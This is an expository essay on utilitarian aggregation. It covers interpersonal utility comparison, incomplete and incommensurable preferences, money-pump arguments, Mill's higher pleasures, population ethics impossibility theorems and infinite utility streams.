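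Broome thinks the theorem itself answers Sen's example, which works only if Bernoulli's hypothesis is false. In arguing for that hypothesis, Broome measured amounts of wellbeing by how much they count when one person faces a gamble. Under Harsanyi's premises, the same utilities also measure how much those amounts count when one person gains and another loses.

On the squared scale, rising from 2 to 6 adds 32 units to Ann's wellbeing, and rising from 6 to 10 adds 64. Yet a given chance of the first rise is worth as much to her as the same chance of the second, and either rise would make up for the same loss to Ben. If the second rise never counts for more than the first, it is hard to see what makes it twice as large.

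A prioritarian can reply that it contains twice as much of something, but must then explain how to measure that thing. Hedonists have a possible answer, because two hours of a steady pleasure might contain twice as much pleasure as one hour, regardless of how much the hours count in gambles. People who think of wellbeing as satisfied preferences have less basis for an answer. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he denies that this feature gives Harsanyi the normative support he needs.

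Even if Broome is right, he has shown only how to space the points on each person's scale, so the council still has to find k. Greaves, who also defends Harsanyi on this point, deliberately sets comparisons between people aside.

### Looking for a common unit

*Equal ranges.* Relative utilitarians give each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, then add. This has the appeal of one person, one vote, since nobody can gain influence by claiming to feel more strongly than others. If X and Y are the only options, each scores 1 and the council has a tie. Adding a third option can break the tie, even if it is one that nobody would choose:

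| Third option (Ann, Ben) | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4), worse than Y for both | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| (7, −4), worse than X for both | 1.67 | 1 | 0.25 |

Adding the option (2, 4) widens Ann's range from 4 to 8, so her loss from moving to Y counts for half as much as before. Adding (7, −4) widens Ben's range from 3 to 9 and reduces the weight of his gain. Hall and colleagues warn that such a rule can be manipulated, because whoever draws up the list of options can affect how the serious ones rank. Measuring each person's range from their worst possible life to their best could prevent this. But k would then depend on the assumption that the distance between those lives is the same for Ann as for Ben, and someone with a severe illness might have much less to gain from even the best policies than a healthy person. Treating everyone's range as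 equal makes more sense as a way to share influence fairly than as a way to measure wellbeing.

Edgeworth's unit of utility was the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure. He regarded the equality of these units between people as a first principle that nobody could prove. In 1975 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived this equality from a principle about majorities. Roughly, the principle is that society is better off if at least half the population notices an improvement and nobody else notices any loss.

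Ng's argument considers gains and losses that are just too small to notice. By his principle, a noticeable gain for half the people outweighs unnoticeable losses for the rest, and the reverse is also true. At the boundary, if social welfare varies smoothly, the gains and losses must cancel out. With four people, one can then make two changes that each leave social welfare as it was:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
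|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both together | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Ann has gained two increments, Dan has lost two, and society is neither better nor worse off. One person's increment therefore has the same value as anyone else's, and the best outcome is the one with the most increments.

Suppose that in a move from X to Y, Ann loses 20 increments and Ben gains 30, so Y is the better policy. If Ann becomes more discerning and notices differences half as large, she loses 40 increments in the same move, and X is better. An expert wine taster notices differences that the rest of us miss, but it doesn't follow that a good bottle does the taster more good. Ng's principle already assumes that noticing matters, because it gives a gain that people notice priority over a loss that they don't. The unit also doesn't suit preference theories,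 on which Parfit's exile is worse off because of misfortunes that the exile never hears about.

*Preferences over being someone else.* Harsanyi's own method was to imagine being in another person's position with that person's tastes and attitudes. His separate 1953 theorem concerns the preferences of an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. If those preferences satisfy the axioms and match Ann's when the observer is certain to be Ann, and likewise for everyone else, the observer ranks policies by average utility.

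The odds at which such an observer is indifferent reveal k. Suppose Cara has a chance p of being Ann and otherwise will be Ben. She is indifferent between X and Y when

4p = 3k(1 − p).

If she is indifferent at p = 0.6, then k is 2, and she should recommend Y. If Dan is indifferent at p = ⅓, then for him k is ⅔, and he should recommend X. Each has consistent preferences of the kind Harsanyi called extended preferences, but they disagree about how Ann's and Ben's utilities compare.

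Harsanyi argued that such disagreements would disappear if people described the alternatives fully enough. Something, such as their upbringing, must cause Cara and Dan to have different preferences. If the description of each life includes those causes, he thought, everyone will rank the lives in the same way. Broome (1993) says in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Cara and Dan would have the same preferences if they had been brought up in the same way. But they weren't, and adding upbringings to the things they compare gives them no reason to agree.

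In his chapter of Fleurbaey and colleagues' collection, Broome says he would rather be a philosopher with a philosopher's values than an economist with an economist's values, and he imagines that many economists prefer the opposite. He knows that he would value economics if he were an economist, but he would rather not have those values. If there is a truth about which life is better, careful people may come to agree on it, but then the truth determines their preferences, whereas a preference theorist needs the preferences to determine what is better.

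In another chapter, the economist Ken Binmore argues that social evolution will eventually make people's extended preferences converge. In his model, people come to treat the preferences of the powerful as more intense, so that a utilitarian distribution gives the powerful as much as they would have taken in a free-for-all. Broome replies that explaining how people come to make such comparisons doesn't show that the comparisons are right.

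Harsanyi later conceded that different judges might reach somewhat different conclusions. He compared them to historians with strong political views, who can't be completely objective but can come reasonably close if they try. That may be good enough when k is obviously 10 or obviously one tenth, but not when Cara and Dan put k on opposite sides of 4/3. Greaves and Lederman show that combining their preferences into a single set leads to a problem like Arrow's, and they recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Broome's *Extended preferences* (1998) concludes that information about preferences alone can never support comparisons between people. Broome takes this as a reason to think that wellbeing is not just a matter of preferences.

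### A unit defined by changes to outcomes

Arrow said of utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote this remark in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* and try to find something to add. They look for a change in the world that can be described without mentioning anyone's preferences and used as a common standard for measuring everyone's utility.

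Let φₜ(x) be the outcome that results from adding t units of some good to outcome x. Adding nothing must leave x as it is, and adding 2 units and then 3 must have the same effect as adding 5. The good is a common unit for a group of people if every member's utility function u satisfies

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every amount t that one can add. Everyone then prefers more of the good to less, and adding the same amount of it to two outcomes never changes which one a person prefers.

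In Caradonna and Raines's first example there are two goods, and each person's utility is the amount of the first plus some function of the second. The function differs from person to person, but one more unit of the first good adds 1 to everybody's utility. Suppose the first good is hectares of public park and the second is the number of evening concerts. Policy Y provides two more hectares than X but six fewer concerts. Ann values each concert as much as a hectare, so she loses 4 hectares' worth of utility in moving from X to Y. Ben lives next door to the concerts and would give up one hectare to be rid of all six, so he gains 3 hectares' worth. If utility is measured in hectares, k is 1 and X has the higher total.

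Fixing a common unit determines each person's utility function except for its zero point. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner must add up people's utilities if the planner ranks outcomes using only utility differences measured in such units, satisfies Arrow's conditions, and treats everyone alike. Earlier theorems reached the same conclusion by assuming that utilities are comparable, whereas Caradonna and Raines specify what would make them comparable.

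Some groups have no common unit. If three people are dividing a fixed sum of money and care only about their own shares, no change pleases all of them, so nothing can serve as the unit in the way the park did. Money may also fail as a measure when people buy things with it. Caradonna and Raines describe three households and two taxes that raise the same revenue. Measured in money at fixed reference prices, the households' losses total 1.55 for a tax on the first good and 1.31 for a tax on the second, so the tax on the second good appears better. But those figures are not in a common unit. If the unit is instead an equal proportional increase in everything a household consumes, the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, and the tax on the first good is better.

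Other groups have too many common units. Ann and Ben would both welcome a package of one hectare and one concert. It is worth 2 hectares to Ann and 5/6 of a hectare to Ben, who dislikes the noise. The package meets every condition for a common unit. Measured in packages, Ann loses 4 ÷ 2 = 2 in the move from X to Y and Ben gains 3 ÷ (5/6) = 3.6, so Y has the higher total. The preferences and policies are the same as before, but k has risen from 1 to 2.4.

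Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that different units generally yield different utilitarian rankings. They show that several familiar rules for gambles over money prizes differ only in the unit they use. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, the result is relative utilitarianism, which gives everyone's utility the same range. Other shifts of probability that everyone welcomes give Harsanyi's sum with other weights. If the unit raises everyone's utility, measured from the worst prize, by the same proportion, the rule adds the logarithms of these utilities, which ranks outcomes the same way as Nash's product.

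For groups with sufficiently varied preferences, these units and combinations of them are the only ones possible. This rules out the squared utilities in Sen's objection but not the logarithms, so it does not show that Harsanyi's sum is the right one. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their numbers measure how happy anyone is, and they say that choosing among the possible units requires further economic or ethical considerations. The council would have to argue that either a hectare of park or a hectare with a concert should count equally for Ann and Ben.

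## Outcomes that may not be rankable

If nothing determines whether one of Ben's units is worth 1 or 2.4 of Ann's, perhaps neither of the council's policies is better, and they aren't equally good either. Many philosophers think that some outcomes also can't be ranked within a single life, where nobody has to compare two people. A single utility function cannot represent an incomplete ranking, because it gives each outcome a real number, and for any two real numbers, either one is greater or they are equal.

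### A slightly better career

The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose Ella has this choice, and the law job pays £60,000. The small-improvement argument has three premises:

1. The law career is neither better nor worse for her than the clarinet career.
2. The law career at £61,000 is better than the law career at £60,000.
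3. The law career at £61,000 is not better than the clarinet career.

If the two careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The law career at £61,000 would then be better than the clarinet career, which premise 3 denies. So the careers are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

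The improvement has to be small, because a large enough salary would make law the better career. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, suggests keeping one career fixed and varying the income from the other. The clarinet career may be clearly better for Ella if law pays £20,000, and law may be clearly better if it pays £500,000. The comparison is hard somewhere in between, say from £40,000 to £90,000, and philosophers disagree about what is true in that range.

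### Four accounts of the middle range

*Ignorance.* Perhaps law becomes the better career at some exact salary, such as £71,350, but Ella doesn't know the figure. She would then have no right to assert premises 1 and 3. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, accepts that this makes it difficult to establish any particular case of incommensurability. This account suits utilitarians because the ordering is complete and the only problem is discovering it. It is fairly plausible for hedonists who think that pleasure has a unit, because each career would then contain a definite amount of pleasure. It is less plausible if Ella's own preferences determine what is good for her and she has no preference between the careers.

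Broome treats "better than" as vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. It may likewise be neither true nor false that law at £60,000 is the better career. On the theory of vagueness he uses, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. He thinks each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ordering. So in such a case it is true that law is better, worse or equally good, although none of the three is true by itself.

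Broome also argues that vagueness rules out real gaps. Suppose there were a range of salaries at which the careers were definitely incomparable. Its upper edge would presumably be blurred. At a salary on that edge, it would be false that the clarinet career was better, but neither true nor false that the law career was. But by Broome's "collapsing principle", if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The law career would therefore be better at that salary, which contradicts the assumption that the edge is blurred. So a range of real gaps would need sharp edges, which Broome finds incredible.

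Broome defends the principle with an example about Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. If it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, the next suburb should clearly be named after Exe. Broome infers that Exe must have been greater. But the fact that Exe may have been greater, and certainly wasn't lesser, is enough reason to choose Exe. Critics have also offered many counterexamples to the principle. Broome concedes that his own view has a sharp boundary where "law is better" stops being true, but he considers this less bad than the alternative.

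*Incommensurability.* Raz thinks it is false that either career is better and false that they are equally good, so the two cannot be ranked against each other. Ella can still choose sensibly, because she has good reasons for each. Raz gives the example of someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of having such a relationship. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more, since that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason.

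Ruth Chang thinks that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good" (*The possibility of parity*, 2002). For instance, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem equally creative either. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. If a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, he is comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo. Critics suspect that this argument relies on vagueness. It resembles the argument that losing one hair never makes anyone bald, which would imply that nobody is bald.

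In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang offers a better argument against Broome. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the matter by deciding where baldness begins. But arbitrarily declaring banking a better career than interior design does not settle which is better. Chang argues that the high stakes of a career choice don't explain this, because a teacher comparing two very different finger paintings can't settle the question arbitrarily either, even though little depends on the answer.

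| Account | Law and clarinet in the middle range | Utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | One exists, but it is unknown |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | Several are equally acceptable |
| Incommensurability | Neither is better and they are not equal | None |
| Parity | They compare in a fourth way | None |

Only the first account gives utilitarians a unique ordering of outcomes. On the others, they could follow Sen, who distinguishes choosing the best option from choosing one that is not worse than any other, and require only the latter. Ella could then meet the requirement even if no career is best. But if most pairs of outcomes are like her careers, this rule permits nearly any choice.

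### Whether gaps lead to losses

Some decision theorists think rational people must not have gaps in their preferences, because they could end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Suppose Ella has the law job at £60,000 and has no preference between the clarinet career and law at any nearby salary. She swaps the law job for the clarinet career, then swaps that for a law job at £59,000. She never accepted anything she ranks below what she had at the time, but she has lost £1,000 a year. Her preferences allow this loss but don't require it, since she could equally well have kept the clarinet career.

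The philosopher Johan Gustafsson designed a stronger one in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He argues that Ella should be cautious, meaning that she should avoid any option that might leave her with something worse than the alternative and cannot give her anything better. She knows in advance that she will get these offers:

1. Take law at £59,000, or go on to offer 2.
2. Take law at £58,000, or go on to offer 3.
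3. Take the clarinet career, or go on to offer 4.
4. Take law at £60,000, or the clarinet career at slightly lower pay.

She works backwards. At offer 4 she might take either option. If she refused offer 3, she could therefore end up with the worse-paid clarinet career and could not get anything she prefers to the ordinary clarinet career, so she would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between law at £58,000 and the ordinary clarinet career, and again she might take either. If she refused offer 1, she could end up with law at £58,000 and could not get anything she prefers to law at £59,000. So she takes the £59,000, although she could have had £60,000 by refusing three times.

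Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written with artificial agents in mind, gives a rule that avoids the trap. Ella should compare whole plans and, among those she finds acceptable, never follow one that was worse than another she could have chosen earlier. She will then refuse £59,000 and £58,000, because another plan leads to £60,000. If she reaches offer 4, she will refuse the worse-paid clarinet career, because she has just passed up a better-paid one. She ends up with law at £60,000 or the clarinet career at full pay. Petersen proves that the rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from such losses, even under uncertainty, if their preferences contain no cycles of a certain kind.

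Gustafsson would object that only the options still available should affect a choice, not those Ella has already turned down. Under Petersen's rule, two people with the same preferences and the same remaining options might have to choose differently because they had turned down different things. This seems a minor drawback, since the rule uses the past only when Ella's preferences don't settle the choice.

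Chang denies that such losses must be irrational. Someone might choose design over banking, then change direction and take a banking job without the year-end bonus. Chang thinks part of the point of hard choices is that they leave people free to do this. This argument is convincing for someone who changes course over several years, but less so for someone who loses £1,000 by accepting a series of offers in one afternoon.

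Even if the trap worked, it would show only that Ella should complete her preferences somehow. Gustafsson points out that she doesn't need to rank every pair in advance, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. But a utilitarian needs the *correct* ranking, and Ella could avoid the trap equally well by ranking either law or the clarinet first.

### What numbers can represent

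In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed how much of utility theory survives without completeness, which he thought perhaps the most questionable of its axioms. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists ordinary reasons why people leave comparisons unresolved, such as lack of time and the cost of computation. Aumann gave conditions under which a utility function u still represents preferences between gambles in one direction:

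if L ≻ M, then the expected value of u is greater for L than for M.

An option with a higher utility need not be better. Law at £60,000 could have a utility of 5 and law at £61,000 a utility of 6, while the clarinet career could have 2, 5.5 or 40. Anyone who chooses the option with the highest number will never choose something when a better option is available. But the numbers also rank pairs that the person does not, and nobody can tell from the numbers which pairs those are. Total wellbeing represents the Pareto ordering in the same one-way manner, since it rises with every Pareto improvement but can also rise when someone loses.

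Several functions together can represent the gaps as well. The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok found conditions under which there is a set U of utility functions such that

L ≽ M if and only if the expected value of u is at least as great for L as for M, for every u in U.

Roughly, preferences must satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends their result to other kinds of incomplete preference. Two functions are enough for Ella, one giving more weight to security and the other to adventure:

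| | Security | Adventure |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 3 |
| Law, slightly better paid | 7 | 4 |
| Law, very well paid | 10 | 9 |
| Clarinet | 4 | 8 |
| Teaching music | 4.5 | 5 |

The slightly better-paid law job scores higher than the ordinary one in both columns. When either of these jobs is compared with the clarinet career, neither option scores higher in both. The very well-paid law job scores higher than all the other options in both columns. The two functions therefore reproduce the small-improvement argument without contradiction.

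However, an even chance of law or the clarinet has an expected value of 5 for security and 5.5 for adventure, so Ella must prefer it to teaching, whose values are 4.5 and 5, even though she prefers neither law nor the clarinet to teaching. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this conflict is general. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, the independence axiom is incompatible with the principle that one gamble is preferable to another only if some outcome of the first is preferable to some outcome of the second. The paper keeps the principle and gives up independence, which von Neumann and Morgenstern needed to derive utilities.

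The same method can help the council. According to Broome, Sen proposed using a range of weights for each person when the exact weights are uncertain, and ranking one option above another if it comes out ahead under all of them. Suppose the council knows only that one of Ben's units is worth k of Ann's, where k is between 1 and 2. Policy Z, which gives Ann 7 of her units and Ben 6 of his, is also available.

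| | Total if k = 1 | Total if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 14 |
| Y | 11 | 16 |
| Z | 13 | 19 |

The totals change at a steady rate as k rises, so a policy with a higher total than another at both ends of the range has a higher total throughout. The council should therefore choose Z, although it cannot rank X and Y. If Z is unavailable, the council cannot use the totals to decide between X and Y. A utilitarian can thus make some choices with only a rough common unit, and how many depends on how narrow the range of k is.

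### Mill's higher pleasures

Mill's ranking of pleasures, like leximin, can be complete even though no utility function can represent it. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed that one pleasure is of higher quality than another if people who know both would not give it up for any quantity of the other. Griffin called this kind of superiority "trumping". On a simple reading of Mill, the life with more higher pleasure is better, and lower pleasure matters only when the amounts of higher pleasure are equal. If we write a life as (h, l), where h is its amount of higher pleasure and l its amount of lower pleasure, this *lexical* ordering ranks (3, 0) above (2, 1000), and (2, 1000) above (2, 999).

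If both amounts can be any real number from zero up, the proof for leximin also applies here. For every h, the pair (h, 1) ranks above (h, 0), so if real-valued utilities matched this ranking, some rational number (a fraction of whole numbers) would have to lie between the utilities of the two pairs. If h′ is greater than h, then (h′, 0) ranks above (h, 1), so the rational number for h′ is greater than the one for h. Every h would therefore need a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers from zero up than rational numbers.

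The proof depends on higher pleasure varying continuously. If higher pleasure (h) came only in whole units, the function h + l/(l + 1), where l is lower pleasure, would rank individual lives correctly, because the fraction never reaches 1. But adding these numbers across people would contradict Mill by letting lower pleasures outweigh higher ones. Three people, each with one unit of lower pleasure and no higher pleasure, would score 0.5 each, and their total of 1.5 would exceed the score of 1 for a person with one unit of higher pleasure and no lower pleasure.

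Vectors, or lists of numbers, avoid this problem. Rabinowicz notes that they might represent how two things compare even when single numbers can't. If we add each kind of pleasure separately, the three people have (0, 3) and the other person has (1, 0). Lexically, (1, 0) ranks above (0, 3), as Mill would want. We can also average vectors over probabilities in the same way. A utilitarian could therefore keep a complete ordering and a sum, although each kind of pleasure would need its own common unit.

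This sum gives lower pleasures almost no influence, because they would matter only when the expected amounts of higher pleasure were exactly equal, which would hardly ever happen. A one-in-a-billion chance of another minute of higher pleasure would outrank a guaranteed hot meal for everyone in a city, if the meals had no effect on higher pleasure. Such a ranking violates the continuity axiom. One could instead rank one vector above another only if it had at least as much of both pleasures and more of one. That avoids the result about hot meals but leaves most pairs of lives incomparable.

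### From agony to a long mild pain

Mill's ranking has a sharp break between two kinds of pleasure. In the 1990s the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that gradual changes create a problem for transitivity. In their argument, two hours of pain at intensity 90 seem worse than one hour of agony at intensity 100, since the pain is nearly as bad and lasts twice as long. Four hours at 81 seem worse still. If we keep making the pain 10% milder and doubling its length, after 44 steps its intensity is just under 1, like a faint headache, and it lasts about two billion years.

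Rachels and Temkin considered series of pains that begin with something like an hour of agony and end with a very long, mild headache. Each pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts much longer. If each pain is worse than the one before and "worse than" is transitive, the headache is worse than the agony. Rachels and Temkin thought that no amount of such mild pain could be worse than agony, so they rejected transitivity. Parfit used a similar series about populations of different sizes.

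Hedonists who multiply intensity by duration have to say that the headache is worse, since the total rises from 100 to about 17 trillion. They may be right, and our reluctance to agree may come from our inability to imagine two billion years of anything.

Others reject one of the steps. Suppose the badness of a pain of intensity q lasting t hours is qt/(t + 1), which never reaches q. The hour of agony then scores 50, while the headache stays below 1 however long it lasts. This gives a complete, transitive ranking with a real-valued utility function, so the series alone does not require giving up transitivity. But nine hours of pain at intensity 90 score 81, and pain at intensity 81 always scores less than 81. A century of pain at intensity 81 would therefore be less bad than nine hours of pain only slightly more intense, which is very hard to believe.

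It is easier to believe that somewhere in the series the longer pain is neither better nor worse than the one before, nor equally bad. This would break the chain without requiring the longer pain to be an improvement at any step. But the two pains must remain unrankable however long the milder one lasts, since otherwise lengthening it would restore the chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang defends this kind of reply for populations but admits that such persistence is implausible in most cases. For example, if two careers are on a par, a large enough rise in the salary of one makes it better than the other.

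Vagueness could explain why every step looks convincing. Each way of making "worse" precise might put the break at a different step. It would then be true that the series breaks somewhere, but not true of any particular step that it breaks there, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any particular hair making him bald. This explains the argument's appeal better than the other replies do, but on each precise meaning there is still a step at which no extra duration is enough.

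Temkin explains this by arguing that different things matter in different comparisons. Duration matters a great deal when comparing two similar pains, but much less when comparing agony with a headache. If he is right, no single scale of badness covers the whole series. Broome regards transitivity as part of the logic of words like "better" and "heavier", so he thinks a relation that isn't transitive could not be betterness.

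People whose preferences form a cycle are also easier to exploit than people whose preferences have gaps. Gustafsson imagines a new professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The professor pays the dean $20 for each swap, from A to C to B and back to A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. A professor who foresaw this would stop after the first swap, but Gustafsson shows how to rearrange the offers so that foresight doesn't help. Even without such offers, a cycle among the available outcomes leaves a utilitarian with no best one to choose.

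## Populations that change in size or never end

In the examples so far, the same people exist whichever option is chosen. But many decisions, such as whether to have a child or how fast to cut carbon emissions, also affect how many people will ever live. A utilitarian sum then needs a true zero as well as a common unit. Suppose that under one policy two people would exist, each with a wellbeing of 5, and under another three people would exist, each with a wellbeing of 3. The first policy has the higher total, 10 to 9. If we add 2 to everyone's score, the second has the higher total, 15 to 14. An interval scale permits that change, so it can't be used to rank the two policies by total wellbeing.

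### What the zero has to mean

A utilitarian has to identify a neutral life to set the zero point for utility. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* describes a neutral life as neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Surveys have not settled which life is neutral. The Happier Lives Institute's pilot produced two candidates for the neutral point, 5.3 and 1.3 out of 10.

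There are several ways to turn individual scores into a value for a population. The total view adds them up, and the average view divides the total by the number of people. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's score before adding, so an extra person improves the outcome only if their life is above c. Compare 100 people with excellent lives at level 80 and 10,000 people whose lives, at level 3, are only just worth living:

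| | 100 people at 80 | 10,000 people at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Average | 80 | 3 |
| Critical-level total (c = 5) | 7,500 | −20,000 |

An interval scale is enough for the average view, because adding 2 to every score raises both populations' averages by 2 and doesn't change their ranking. It isn't enough for the critical-level view, because someone must also specify which life is at level c, even though adding 2 to both c and every score doesn't change that view's rankings.

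Both views have the unpleasant consequence that adding a miserable life can be better than adding lives worth living. Suppose we can add to the 100 excellent lives either one person in misery at −50 or another 100 people with good lives at 50. The miserable person would bring the average down to 78.7, and the 100 others would bring it down to 65, so adding the miserable person is better on the average view. It is also better on the critical-level view if the alternative is 20 people at level 1, because they would lower that view's total by 80, while the miserable person would lower it by only 55. Thomas lists a condition called Non-Sadism, which says that adding lives worth living is never worse than adding lives that are not. Both views violate it, and the total view does not.

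### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view has a different problem, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion and made famous in 1984. The 100 excellent lives add up to 8,000, so 2,667 lives at level 3 would have a higher total. The same arithmetic works however good the excellent lives are and however many there are. In *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius states the conclusion as the claim that for any perfectly equal population with very high wellbeing, some population with very low positive wellbeing is better, other things being equal.

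Some utilitarians accept this. They can say that we are bad at imagining large numbers, and that a life at level 3 is by definition good for the person living it. But the total view also implies that the larger population can be better even if it also contains people whose lives are terrible. Arrhenius (2011) calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. If we add 1,000 people at −20 to the 10,000 at level 3, the total is 10,000, which is still more than 8,000.

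Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that no theory avoids all such results. An early one, from Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, shows that any theory that ranks populations by wellbeing and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications. The theorem that Thomas numbers second is short enough to go through in full. It uses four conditions:

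- *Quality.* Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, of any size, whose lives are barely worth living.
- *Dominance Addition.* Making everyone better off and also adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- *Inequality Aversion.* If a few people are well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to be at the same level, slightly above where the badly off were.
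- *Egalitarian Dominance.* Of two equal populations of the same size, the one with higher wellbeing is better.

Suppose the 100 people at level 80 are a population of the kind that Quality describes, and consider four populations:

| | Who exists |
|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 80 |
| B | 100 people at 81 and 9,900 people at 1 |
| C | 10,000 people at 2 |
| D | 10,000 people at 3 |

Dominance Addition implies that B is at least as good as A. Inequality Aversion implies that C is at least as good as B, if 9,900 badly off people are enough. (If they aren't, the condition implies that some larger number is, and we can use that instead.) Egalitarian Dominance implies that D is better than C. So D is better than A in any transitive ranking. But Quality implies that A is at least as good as D, so no transitive ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

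This argument requires very little measurement. It uses only judgements about who is better off and whether a life is excellent or barely worth living, and it never adds one person's wellbeing to another's. Earlier versions of Inequality Aversion mentioned average wellbeing, which presupposes an interval scale. According to Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, one theorist had proposed to escape Parfit's paradox by denying that wellbeing has such a scale. This proposal fails because the paper's theorem doesn't assume an interval scale.

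Each of the three views avoids the circle by violating a condition that produces it. The total rises at every step from A to D, so the total view violates Quality. The average falls from 80 to 1.8 between A and B, so the average view violates Dominance Addition, as does the critical-level view. Dominance Addition is hard to give up, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living.

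Someone who thinks, like Mill, that some goods outrank any quantity of others can deny Inequality Aversion. If the 100 people lose something of a higher kind in falling from 81 to 2, no number of gains from 1 to 2 can make up for it. But Thomas points out that we can divide the distance from 81 to 2 into steps so small that each is like the pleasure of eating one gram of chocolate. If no single gram can outweigh everybody else's gains, it is hard to see how all the grams together could. A defender of higher goods has to say either that some small step in the series is enormously important or that no series of small steps connects the two levels. The series from agony to a mild headache raises the same difficulty.

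Giving up completeness does not remove the contradiction by itself. Suppose we weaken Dominance Addition to the claim that B is not *worse* than A, so that the two may be incomparable. Quality still implies that A is at least as good as D, and D is better than C, which is at least as good as B. A is therefore better than B, which contradicts the weakened principle. To avoid this, we must also weaken Quality to the claim that D is not better than A. Then A can be incomparable with all three of the others. This seems to me the least bad response for someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion unbelievable, but it leaves a utilitarian unable to rank a small flourishing population against a vast drab one.

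### Adding up an endless future

So far each population has been finite, but if there will always be another generation, the sum of utilities may not exist. Economists usually treat such a future as a stream (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where each number is the utility of one generation. The sum is infinite whether every generation has 1 or every generation has 2, so comparing the sums doesn't show that the second future is better, even though every generation in it is better off.

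Some infinite sums are finite but depend on the order of addition. Suppose good and bad generations alternate, with utilities

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

The running total settles down at about 0.69. If we take the same numbers in a different order, with two bad generations after each good one, we get

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

which settles down at about 0.35. Every generation appears exactly once in each sum. One could insist on adding in order of time, but that gives no order for people who live at the same time, and if space contains infinitely many people, their total may have no definite value.

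A utilitarian could give up the sum and ask only for a ranking that respects what made the sum attractive. Two conditions seem essential:

- *Strong Pareto.* If no generation is worse off in stream x than in stream y, and at least one is better off, x is better.
- *Finite anonymity.* If x becomes y when finitely many generations exchange their utilities, x and y are equally good.

Under the second condition, it doesn't matter when people live. For a finite population, the ordinary sum meets both conditions and ranks every outcome. For endless streams, economists gradually discovered how much the two conditions rule out.

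In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no complete ordering can meet both conditions and also be continuous, a result he credited to Menahem Yaari. Continuity roughly means that tiny changes in everyone's utility never make a stream jump in the ranking. Whether an ordering is continuous depends on how one measures the distance between streams. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete ordering can meet both conditions if it doesn't have to be continuous in Diamond's sense.

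Svensson started from the comparisons that the two conditions settle. For instance, (3, 1, 1, 1, …) is better than (1, 2, 1, 1, …), because exchanging the first two numbers of the first sequence gives (1, 3, 1, 1, …), which is better by Pareto. The resulting ordering is partial and leaves many pairs unranked, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), since no finite number of exchanges makes either sequence at least as high as the other in every position. Svensson then used Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem that any partial ordering can be extended to a complete one that keeps all its rankings.

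In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (2003), Basu and Mitra showed that no utility function can represent such an ordering, even if each generation's utility can only be 0 or 1. The reason is much the same as for leximin. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generation n has 1 if qₙ is less than r, and 0 otherwise. Let z(r) be the same stream with one of the zeros raised to 1. By Pareto, z(r) is better than x(r), so a utility function would have to leave a gap between their numbers.

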